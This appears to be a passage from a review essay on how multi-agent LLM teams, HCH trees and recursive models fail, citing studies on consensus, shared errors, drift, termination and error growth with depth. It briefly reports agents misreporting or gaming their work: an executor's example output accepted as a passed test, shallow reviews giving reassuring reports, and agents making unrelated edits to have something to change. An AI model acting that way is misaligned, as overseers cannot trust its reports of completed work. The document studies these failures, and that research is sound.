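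- **Premature consensus (60 per cent).** The agents agree too early, or follow the majority without checking whether it is right.

Recovery failure, a broad category that includes persistent wrong framing, covers 94.9 per cent of the failed runs. This figure is uninformative by itself, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 successful runs that had gone beyond the first round. The table gives the percentage of runs with each type of error, excluding the programming tasks.

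| Error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Communication | 35 | 18 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Consensus | 51 | 93 |
| Recovery | 37 | 94 |
| Premature consensus | 20 | 71 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8 | 60 |

At least one error appeared in 91.2 per cent of the successful runs, and reasoning errors were at least as common in those runs as in the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the important difference is whether a team recovers from its mistakes.

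A difference in the labelling prompts seriously weakens the comparison. The prompt for successful runs did not reveal the outcome, while the prompt for failed runs presupposed a failure. An annotator who knows that the answer was wrong can easily call quick agreement premature, but might find no fault with the same conversation if the answer had been right. Communication errors were, surprisingly, more common in successful runs, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to the different prompts. They interpret only the large gaps between successful and failed runs.

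Some of the large gaps may not be real. Another experiment used 152 pairs of discussions, each pair with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and the annotator wasn't told which answers were right. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of the 304 discussions, split almost evenly between those with right and wrong answers. It isn't clear whether the gap disappeared because the outcome was hidden or because pairing removed differences in question difficulty. Either way, the contrast between 20 and 71 per cent is poor evidence that premature consensus causes wrong answers. Persistent wrong framing shows the largest gap, but the paired experiment did not cover it.

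Very early agreement is a good sign. When all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, before seeing each other's work, they were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for longer discussions. Easy questions presumably explain much of this difference. Errors were most frequent in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. A team's growing confidence is no reason to trust its answer, because over the whole discussion the agents' stated confidence rose by 10 points out of 100 when the final answer was wrong and by only 6 when it was right.

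### Changing the size and structure of the team

Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one feature. Retrieval, which lets agents look up documents, had by far the largest effect. It cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. Many of the teams without retrieval probably failed because they didn't know the facts, and better discussion would not have supplied them.

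Changes to the team itself did much less:

- Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer or failed to recover after an agent gave no answer.
- A supervisor who questioned the agents and guided the discussion reduced switching back and forth between answers, but not the failure rate.
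- Explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect.

On one set of questions, teams with roles got 67 to 76 per cent right and teams without them got 32 to 39 per cent. But the role of evidence reader came with access to the supporting documents, so the difference may not be due to roles alone.

Larger teams were less likely to adopt a right answer held by a minority, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to gain reliability by adding copies. When some agents began with the right answer but the majority was wrong, the team ended up right in about 41 per cent of cases with three agents, 22 per cent with five and 12 per cent with seven (calculated from the reported rates of rescue and suppression). Some decline is unsurprising, since a lone agent faces six others in a team of seven and only two in a team of three. But a larger team's extra chances to find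 the right answer help only if the team recognises that answer when one member has it.

Overall, discussion still helped more often than it hurt. It turned a wrong initial majority into a right final answer in 20.7 per cent of runs and did the reverse in 3.6 per cent. It spoiled more answers than it corrected only on the ethics questions. Discussion may not have been necessary for these corrections, though, since a model can also correct itself when told to review its work.

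### Copies that discuss and copies that work alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) with teams of ten copies of one small model. The copies answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In one condition, they read each other's reasoning before revising. In another, each saw only its own previous answer. In a third, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to show whether extra text alone made a difference. The table gives the percentage of questions each team got right.

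| Model and task | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 21 | 31 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 61 | 65 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science and logic | 45 | 44 | 48 |
| Ministral 3 8B, science and logic | 62 | 65 | 65 |

Discussion was worse than working alone in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as many tokens and made the teams look more reliable than they were. On science and logic, an average of 90 per cent of the Qwen copies agreed on an answer after discussion, compared with 82 per cent of those that worked alone, but the answers after discussion were right less often.

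The results show that accuracy can rise over several rounds without the conversation causing it. A capable model might still gain from a full exchange, which this experiment did not test. These models were weak, and the experimenters cut each copy's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so the copies had little to discuss.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that teams often discarded right answers. At least one Llama copy had the right answer to 69 per cent of the science and logic questions, but the team got only 45 per cent right. Some of those copies were probably lucky, since at least one of ten agents guessing among four options will often be right.

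### Why agents give up correct answers

Wynn and colleagues found that in teams of three, more agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. This can happen even when agents with right answers are less likely to change them, if most agents start out right. For example, if 5 per cent of 80 right agents switch to a wrong answer and 15 per cent of 20 wrong agents correct themselves, four right answers are lost and only three are gained.

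An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent had given it, and less likely the more agents had. This could be deference or a sensible response to evidence. An agent that can't tell who is right should take two answers that contradict its own seriously, at least if the other agents reached them independently.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after thinking again and after seeing its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. The change corrected a wrong answer in 30 per cent of the cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 34 per cent, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 36 per cent. The peers' arguments evidently influenced the agents, but did not reliably lead them to correct answers.

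Peers' answers alone can have a large effect too. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64 per cent of the time when its peers gave no reasons and 87 per cent when they gave relevant but wrong reasons. Both rates are inflated because the sample was limited to cases where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, but most of the effect did not require an argument.

These agents had no conflicting interests either. Wynn and colleagues even told the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for agreeing. Agents with correct answers still gave them up about as often as before, and in many cases more often. An imaginary payoff is not a real incentive, but the result fits Wentworth's view of bureaucracies better than Dai's.

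Shared errors may be a bigger problem than giving in to a majority. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17, an agent had proposed the right answer but the final selection missed it. That leaves at most 18 in which a correct agent gave way to a wrong consensus. Protecting dissenters would not help much in the 65 debates where the agents shared the error.

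### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and habits, so an argument that seems sound to one will probably seem sound to the others. If the model tends to overlook the cost of food when working out a budget, three copies may all give the same wrong answer and find nothing to discuss.

Pitre and colleagues report that their same-model teams had fewer communication failures and more recovery failures than their mixed teams, which fits this account. In the main text, they suggest that copies coordinate easily but share blind spots. However, they say in an appendix that they do not compare the two kinds of team because the teams answered different questions. Much of the same-model work was programming, where failures might have looked different whichever models had done it. The pattern is at most a reason to look for better evidence.

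That evidence comes from studies of whether models make the same mistakes when they work separately. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight models each answer every question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers from the same model matched. For example, if a model answers the party question wrongly six times, giving 8 four times and 12 twice, then seven of the 15 possible pairs of wrong answers match, a rate of 47 per cent.

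When two copies of the same Qwen3 model both answered a ten-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time if they answered directly and 75 to 77 per cent if they reasoned first, across the two models tested. Random wrong choices would match 11 per cent of the time. Reasoning increased the rate in all ten comparisons, even though the weights were identical with reasoning on and off. It did not make voting much less useful overall, because the models also made far fewer mistakes, but when a reasoning model was wrong, another copy was more likely to give the same wrong answer.

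Different models also share errors, though apparently somewhat less. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42 per cent of the time, about three times the rate expected by chance. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so replacing weak models with strong ones will not make their remaining errors independent.

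Among the strongest models, choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two replies was better. On one set of replies, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among several Gemini models. The correlation was 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and a weaker open-weight one.

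People also share errors, but less than models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. In this respect, copies of a model are at a disadvantage to a human organisation, whose members have different experience.

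### Whether mixing models helps

If shared errors are the problem, using different models seems an obvious remedy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested this on five debate methods. When all the agents used the same model, no method significantly beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than a fifth of its 36 comparisons. All five methods improved when each answer came from a randomly chosen model.

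Beating a same-model team is not enough to justify a mixed team, however, because a developer who has several models could use the best one alone. Wynn and colleagues gave a test of general knowledge to a team with one copy each of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Discussion raised the team's score from 58 to 63 per cent, but GPT-4o mini alone scored 83 per cent. Across seven mixed teams and three tasks, only one of the 21 results after discussion was better than the team's best member alone, and that 1.4-point difference could easily be chance.

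Weaker agents could make a stronger one perform worse. In a team of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, discussion reduced the team's score on the same test from 40 to 28 per cent, while Llama alone scored 56 per cent.

Voting without discussion has a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of multiple-choice law questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted those that got it right. In Kohli's study too, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel of nine.

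Mixing models involves a trade-off because the models whose errors differ most from a strong model's are often much weaker, and a simple majority vote gives their mistakes the same weight as the strong model's correct answers. Equally strong models with different errors would be better, but the studies of leading models suggest that these are hard to find. Mixing models also does not stop discussion from narrowing a team's ideas. In creative writing tasks, *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that debate made the results more alike even with agents from several model families, though it also improved their quality.

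A basic HCH tree avoids the social part of the problem because a copy of H cannot see the answers of the copies beside it, and so cannot defer to them. If the copy above asks several of them the same question, it will see any disagreement that a conversation between them might have hidden.

Shared blind spots are harder to avoid, because every member of the tree is by definition a copy of the same person. This weakens Collman's argument that a deep tree could devote most of its copies to checking. If a thousand copies all overlook the food, they will all approve the answer 8. Asking copies different questions would help more than adding checkers. A copy asked only to list every charge at each venue has a better chance of noticing the $5, even if it would have missed it while solving the whole problem. But the copy above has to ask for the list, and it may see no need to if it has the same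 blind spot.

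## Losing the task, stopping too early and checking too little

A team can find the right answer and then replace it with the answer to a different question. In one trace published by Cemri and colleagues, two AG2 agents work on a school maths problem. John takes $10,000 to a market and buys three goats at $500 each and two cows at $1,500 each. The problem asks how much he spent. One agent correctly works out $4,500, but then subtracts it from the $10,000 and gives $5,500 as the final answer. Another problem states that Courtney said 48 people were at a concert and asks what number she gave. The agents answer 8, the difference between her figure and the true one.

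These are cases of task derailment. The agents may have answered a more familiar question than the one they were given. Many of the AG2 problems come from GSM-Plus, a set of altered versions of older, widely used problems. School problems about shopping often ask how much money is left. A long context is an unlikely cause, because each problem is only a few lines long. A single agent could make the same mistake, but in a team the partner might notice it.

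### Drift in long debates

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, measured a more gradual loss, which they call problem drift. Three agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, each playing a different expert, discussed a problem for seven turns and voted on a solution after every turn. If *M<sub>r</sub>* is the score of the solution after turn *r*, from 0 to 1, the change in that turn is

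*F<sub>r</sub>* = *M<sub>r</sub>* − *M*<sub>*r*−1</sub>

A debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero, meaning its current score is lower than its first. It recovers if it later gets back to its first score or better. The table gives percentages for six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Drifted at some point | Drifting debates that recovered | Worse after seven turns than after one | Better after seven turns than after one |
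|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 89 | 20 | 70 | 27 |
| Translation | 76 | 9 | 70 | 13 |
| Summarising | 75 | 19 | 54 | 38 |
| Following detailed instructions | 21 | 45 | 12 | 6 |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 13 | 26 | 9 | 4 |
| Algebra | 8 | 39 | 5 | 4 |

The first three rows greatly exaggerate the problem. For these tasks, the score measures how closely a text resembles one reference text, and any fall in the score counts as drift. In one debate, the agents had translated a German sentence as "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending". The agent playing a native English speaker admitted that this version was suitable but wanted "such a claim" and "presumptuous" instead. Both translations are good, but switching from one to the other could count as drift if it lowered the score slightly.

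Questions with one right answer are more informative. Over the six multiple-choice tasks, 7.5 per cent of debates went from a right answer after the first turn to a wrong one after the seventh, and 5.2 per cent went from wrong to right (calculated from Becker and colleagues' counts). The six extra turns therefore lowered accuracy slightly. Teams corrected 16 per cent of their wrong first answers and lost 11 per cent of their right ones, but accuracy still fell because about two thirds of teams had started out right.

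Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and most often found a lack of progress (35 per cent), followed by poor feedback (26 per cent) and a lack of clarity (25 per cent). Despite the name "drift", agents went off topic or disobeyed instructions in only 21 per cent. Becker and colleagues also measured how closely the messages resembled the task description and found almost no correlation with changes in the score.

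A more plausible cause of the drift is the instruction in every prompt to "Improve the current solution". In 99 per cent of debates, the agents first agreed within two turns, and were then told for at least five more turns to improve a solution they had already accepted. A lengthening context does not explain the drift, because every prompt repeated the task and included only the previous turn's messages. On MMLU-Pro, the largest loss also came early, in the second turn.

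To detect drift without knowing the right answers, Becker and colleagues had the same model compare each solution with the one before it. On MMLU-Pro, this judge found 57 per cent of the drifting turns, but only 15 per cent of its alarms were correct. Drifting turns are rare, so false alarms outnumber correct ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. The reported rates imply that about 24 turns in 1,000 drift, and that the judge would catch 14 of them and raise 78 false alarms.

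Becker and colleagues tested two repairs on 373 MMLU-Pro questions, using the known answers to decide when to step in. Without a repair, an average of 49 debates drifted. Regenerating the bad turn reduced this to about 36, and adding a fourth agent to give feedback reduced it to about 40. Adding the feedback agent therefore prevented about 19 per cent of the cases, well below the 31 per cent in the paper's abstract. The paper's conclusion attributes the higher figure to weaker agents.

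When the repairs relied on the judge instead of the known answers, regenerating turns cut the average accuracy loss over seven turns from 4.65 to 2.59 points. For the much smaller Qwen2 7B, feedback cut the loss from 3.66 to 0.08 points. Even the repaired debates ended slightly less accurate than they started, so these teams would have done better on average to stop after one turn.

### Comparison with goal displacement

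In his 1938 paper *Social Structure and Anomie*, the sociologist Robert Merton described groups in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves. Sociologists call this goal displacement. An official may insist on a rule even when following it defeats its purpose, partly because officials earn promotions and pensions by following rules.

Something similar happens in agent teams. The agent that reworded a suitable translation was supposed to improve drafts by criticising them, but it kept criticising when there was nothing to fix. HyperAgent is a clearer case. Its agents could not reproduce a bug in matplotlib, so they took unrelated steps to find something to edit, as if making an edit were the aim.

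The causes are less similar. None of these agents had a promotion or pension at stake, which supports Wentworth. The support is weak, though, because a prompt requiring an improvement every turn may be enough to explain the rewording.

Other cases that look like displacement may be forgetting. While working on a different bug, a HyperAgent agent found that a library called lightgbm was not installed and replaced it in the test code with something that was. After repairing another part of the installation, it reported that lightgbm was missing and gave instructions to install it, as though it had never replaced it. The agent had lost track of an earlier decision rather than turned a subtask into an end in itself, and a reminder might have been enough. But Becker and colleagues reminded their agents of the task on every turn, and the debates still drifted.

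### Knowing when to stop

Most teams have to decide for themselves when to stop, which is hard because no member sees everything. Suppose four agents, A to D, must count how often each number occurs in a long list. A splits the list into quarters, and after that each agent knows only what it has done and what others have sent it. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines four ways such a team can fail to finish properly. In these definitions, an "event" is any task, message or result that agents pass on.

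| Failure | Definition | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits a final answer while some work is unresolved | A adds up three counts and submits the total before D's count arrives | Return the answer to A with a note of what is missing |
| Missing termination | No work remains, but no agent submits an answer | The total is ready, and each agent expects another to submit it | Tell the agents that no work remains |
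| Orphaned event | An event has no recipient for too long | A creates the fourth quarter but sends it to nobody | Send it back to A |
| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent does anything for too long | A waits for D's count, while D waits for A to confirm the format | Send a new message to every agent |

The software detects these failures by drawing a graph while the team works. An arrow runs from an agent's activity to each event it produces, and from each event to the activity it triggers. If an unresolved piece of work has no path to the final answer, the team answered too early. The software can do this without understanding the task, but it can't judge quality, so it would detect that D's count is missing but not that the count is wrong.

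Yang and colleagues tested the repairs on artificial tasks in ten settings, with ten runs of each version. Their error score is the share of the work missing from the answer plus any surplus from work done twice. The average error fell in nine settings. With four equally capable agents, it fell from 8 to 2.5 per cent when they had as much work as they could process in one pass, but only from 69 to 59 per cent when they had twice as much.

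The evidence for the repairs is weaker than these averages suggest. Only three of the reductions were statistically significant, and the error was still above 50 per cent in each. All three came from settings with a double load, where an agent had to notice that work remained after every agent had finished a piece. The teams were bad at this even when the software flagged the remaining work. The number of detected failures also rose in every setting, often tripling. A team whose early answer is sent back has to keep working, and more can then go wrong.

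In a separate demonstration with 20 agents, the team without repairs produced nothing in 120 seconds, while the team with repairs gave a valid answer within 70 seconds. The software caught four early submissions and one missing submission. These results come from a single case.

The design of a team strongly affects which of these mistakes it makes. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder. According to their automated annotator, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and stopped too early in one, while MetaGPT failed to recognise when to stop in three runs and stopped too early in 47. The annotator makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

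The designs of ChatDev and MetaGPT suggest an explanation. In ChatDev, pairs of agents talk until one writes an agreed marker, so they can easily go on too long. MetaGPT follows a fixed sequence of steps, which can end before the program is ready. A fixed sequence may therefore replace running too long with stopping too early, without making the agents better at judging whether the work is complete.

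A marker can also fail because its designers did not foresee every way a task might end. In an AG2 trace, the problem leaves out how much ribbon Monica has. One agent correctly replies that the problem can't be solved. Its partner repeats the instruction to continue and put the answer in a box, and the exchange repeats. In a revised prompt, Cemri and colleagues told the agent to write "None" in the box when a problem has no solution.

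A basic HCH tree avoids several of these failures because every question has one asker, who waits for the reply. Every result therefore has a recipient, and no copy has to guess who will submit the answer. But a copy can still answer before it has asked enough questions, and the copy above it sees only the answer.

### Checking what is easy to check

A team could catch many premature submissions by checking its work before it stops. ChatDev has agents that review and test programs, but their checks can be very shallow. One of its chess programs compiled but had faults when used, and the reviewers had not checked it against the rules of chess.

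ChatDev also failed to produce a proper version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The first program chose its words from a fixed list. The user then explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, but ChatDev's next version still used one and had new errors. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the team interprets requests. That may explain the first program, but the second request was hard to misread, and a reviewer who compared it with the code should have seen the list.

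Many of the reviewing agents that Cemri and colleagues studied checked only whether code compiled or still contained "TODO" notes, even though their prompts asked for thorough checks. Such checks are attractive because they take one step and give a definite answer. To check that a chess program follows the rules, a reviewer has to recall them, set up test positions and work out what should happen in each. If a word game wrongly uses a fixed word list, the fault is even harder to find by playing, because the game runs normally. A reviewer can find it only by comparing the code with the request.

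A shallow check can also produce a truthful and reassuring report. Suppose a chess program breaks one of 20 rules and a reviewer tests five of them at random. The reviewer will miss the fault three times out of four, and can then honestly report that every test passed.

MetaGPT's tests for another chess program show how this happens. The tests shown by Cemri and colleagues check that a knight, a bishop, a rook, a queen and a king can each make one legal move. None of them checks that the program rejects an illegal move, so a program that let these pieces move anywhere would pass. The code they show has rules only for pawns, followed by a note to add the other pieces.

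Sometimes an agent accepts a check that never happened. During a bug fix, HyperAgent's executor, the agent that runs tests, said its output was "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

Running a program does not help if the agents have given it the wrong calculation. In another AG2 problem, Sally remembers eight of her quiz scores, has forgotten one and knows that the average is 70. The agents counted ten quizzes instead of nine and gave the forgotten score as 130. The arithmetic was correct for ten quizzes, so repeating it would have produced the same answer. Comparing 130 with Sally's other scores, none of which was above 100, would have given the agents a reason to check how they had set up the problem.

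## Errors that grow with the depth of decomposition

When a small team misses a fault, the fault usually reaches the user and goes no further. In a tree of agents, the agent one level up builds on the faulty work, and agents at higher levels build on the result. Each extra level also adds many more places where a fault can start.

Suppose each copy asks three subquestions and the tree has four levels below the root. It then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes, where a node is one copy answering one question. Suppose also that a node is right 99 per cent of the time when the answers from below are right, and that one error anywhere ruins the final answer. The chance that all 121 nodes are right is 0.99<sup>121</sup>, or about 30 per cent. A fifth level would bring the tree to 364 nodes and cut the chance to under 3 per cent.

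Designers could put three copies of a model at every node and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, two or more will be wrong at a given node only 0.03 per cent of the time, and the tree will be right about 96 per cent of the time. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make. If the copies share half of each node's errors, the tree is right only about 54 per cent of the time with three copies at each node, and 55 per cent with a thousand.

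These figures assume that all nodes are equally reliable, that the root needs every answer, and that errors at different nodes are independent. The last assumption may make the tree look less reliable than it is. If nodes tend to fail together, the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer trees, so more trees have none.

The harshest assumption is that nobody notices a bad answer. In an HCH tree the copy above reads each reply, and it may see that something is wrong and ask again. Let *e* be the chance that a node makes a mistake of its own, *b* the number of subquestions and *r* the chance that a parent accepts a bad answer and is misled by it. If *q<sub>d</sub>* is the chance that a node with *d* levels below it gives a wrong answer, then

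*q*<sub>*d*+1</sub> = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *r q<sub>d</sub>*)<sup>*b*</sup>

with *q*<sub>0</sub> = *e*. The table gives the results for the tree of 121 nodes.

| Arrangement | Final answer right |
|---|---|
| One copy per node, no checking | 30% |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 96% |
| Vote of three, half of the errors shared | 54% |
| One copy per node, parents correct half of the bad answers | 88% |
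| One copy per node, parents correct nine in ten | 99% |

In the last two rows, the effect of depth depends on how many bad answers parents correct. When they correct nine in ten, extra levels do almost no harm, because every parent above an error has a chance to correct it. When they correct only half, the success rate keeps falling as the tree deepens, to about 23 per cent. The dividing line is *br* = 1. To stay below that, a parent with three subquestions has to catch more than two thirds of the bad answers it receives, and a parent with ten has to catch more than 90 per cent.

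Collman's hope that agents in a deep tree could catch each other's errors depends on how independently its readers miss errors. If immediate parents catch nine in ten errors, but everyone above them misses the same ones they do, the tree is right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if the readers missed errors independently.

Iterated amplification builds only one level at a time, but errors can accumulate over its rounds in the same way. If X learns to reproduce the team's mistakes exactly, four rounds with three subquestions each give the same 30 per cent as the tree. Distillation might do better, since a model trained on many answers could average out the random errors, but like a vote, it would keep the mistakes the copies make consistently.

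### Ought's trials with people

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran the human trials that come closest to HCH. They were based on an idea Ought called factored cognition, in which people solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that each make sense alone. In Ought's web application (Ought, 2018), each participant saw one question, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write subquestions for other people. Groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations met for seven one-hour sessions, and in most sessions they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test.

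One person answers such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice, and tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the trials had not yet reached the difficult part.

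*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a second trial, in which work passed along a chain instead of being split into a tree. Programmers took ten-minute turns at a mathematical puzzle, each starting from the code and shared notes that earlier players had left. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Most problems had too few turns for a fair comparison, but the longest chain failed even after 41 players and nearly seven hours of work.

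That chain probably failed because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. The error was still there when the program reached the last player. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Splitting the work helped with jobs of this kind, but it made an error in the overall program much harder to find.

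Goldhaber and Evans did not continue the relay. Goldhaber later said it had not been very informative, because the poor results could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

By 2019 Ought had also stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces. One reason, according to its *What we do and why* (2019), was that any interesting task required an extremely large tree. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. In the new trials, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between an honest expert and one who was trying to mislead. Both experts had read a whole music review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who had to decide in the same way which reply was honest.

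The trees of subquestions were still too large. In one, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Skilled participants also made careless mistakes, so Ought concluded that several people would have to do each piece and vote, which makes the trees even larger.

In its last published trial, Ought (2020) simplified the design by using arguments that were already complete. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against the subclaims. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations. The procedure accepted the claim only if every step seemed valid.

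Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. The procedure classified 65 per cent of the claims correctly with one level of evidence and 69 per cent with two. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. The difference between one level and two is about one claim out of 49, and Ought chose the cut-off points afterwards to fit the same claims. Other reasonable settings gave 55 or 59 per cent for two levels. The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

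With two levels and the best setting, the procedure accepted only one of 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of 24 true ones. Arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so that rejection rate is roughly what would result if each step of a true argument had an 81 per cent chance of passing. At that rate, a true argument with 20 steps would pass about 1.5 per cent of the time. A strict checker's false alarms therefore accumulate with depth, just as errors do.

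Some of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were adults, since one had finished college, but the evidence was scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short quotation. The judge of that step could reason well and still be wrong. Voting does not help, because all the judges of a step lack the same context.

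Ought ended these trials in late 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that first supported forecasting and later research. Ought said in a 2022 question-and-answer session that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the method. When a trial failed, the staff often couldn't tell whether they should have simplified the task or whether decomposition did not work for it. They expected that their lessons would not carry over to other uses. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai found the results inconclusive and asked whether any more had followed.

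The trials are weak evidence about the limits of decomposition, because the participants had little practice and the time limits were severe. They are better evidence about how much time and effort decomposition takes. Some of that work would be much quicker or easier for a model, which can read ten pages of notes in seconds and doesn't tire after two months.

### From summaries of books to models that call themselves

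In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels recursively. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People who had not read the book could judge each step quickly, because they only had to compare a short text with its summary. The results were sensible, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5 per cent of books.

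The arithmetic of errors leaves out the information that summaries lose. If each summary keeps a given detail 80 per cent of the time, the detail will survive four levels only 41 per cent of the time. The copy one level up is unlikely to notice a missing detail, since the summary can read well without it. The copy writing the summary often can't know what to keep. For example, a key hidden in the second chapter of a book may matter only in the thirtieth, which another copy is reading.

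Later systems avoid some of this loss by keeping the original text available. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores a long input in a programming environment instead of the model's context. At first the model sees only the length of the text, its opening and instructions for reading the rest. It writes code to search the text, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. The replies stay in the program's memory, so the model can combine thousands of them without reading each one. If a reply looks wrong, the model can reread the original text.

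Zhang and colleagues set a maximum depth for calls between models. At depth 0, the model can use code but can't call other copies. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at depths 2 and 3, the models it calls can also make calls. The four tasks were questions about a body of code (CodeQA), questions whose answers need facts from several of 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), questions that require labelling and counting nearly every entry in a long list (OOLONG), and questions about nearly every *pair* of entries (OOLONG-Pairs). The scores are out of 100.

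| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20 | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0 | 46 | 45 | 68 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36 | 44 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
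| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

Most of the improvement on the first two tasks was already present at depth 0, so it came from storing the text outside the context. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus were far too long for either model to read at once, which explains the zeros. Calls to other copies made a clearer difference, especially for GPT-5, on the two OOLONG tasks, which require a judgement about almost every entry. Qwen3-Coder could use these calls to work through the entries line by line, but had to rely on keywords without them.

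Greater depth did not consistently lower scores. GPT-5 averaged 67 over the four tasks at depth 1 and 71 at depth 3. Almost all of the gain came from OOLONG-Pairs, which has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder's average fell from 43 to 41, because losses on three tasks outweighed a large gain on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often writes code that doesn't run, and at greater depth the copies it calls must also write code, so they make the same kind of error. The depths are upper limits, so a model allowed three levels may use only one.

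Recursion can also waste effort. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes models that overthink and make redundant calls, causing malformed answers, long delays and a sharp increase in token use. In the original tests, the typical recursive run with GPT-5 cost less than giving the text to the model directly, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average above the cost of the direct approach.

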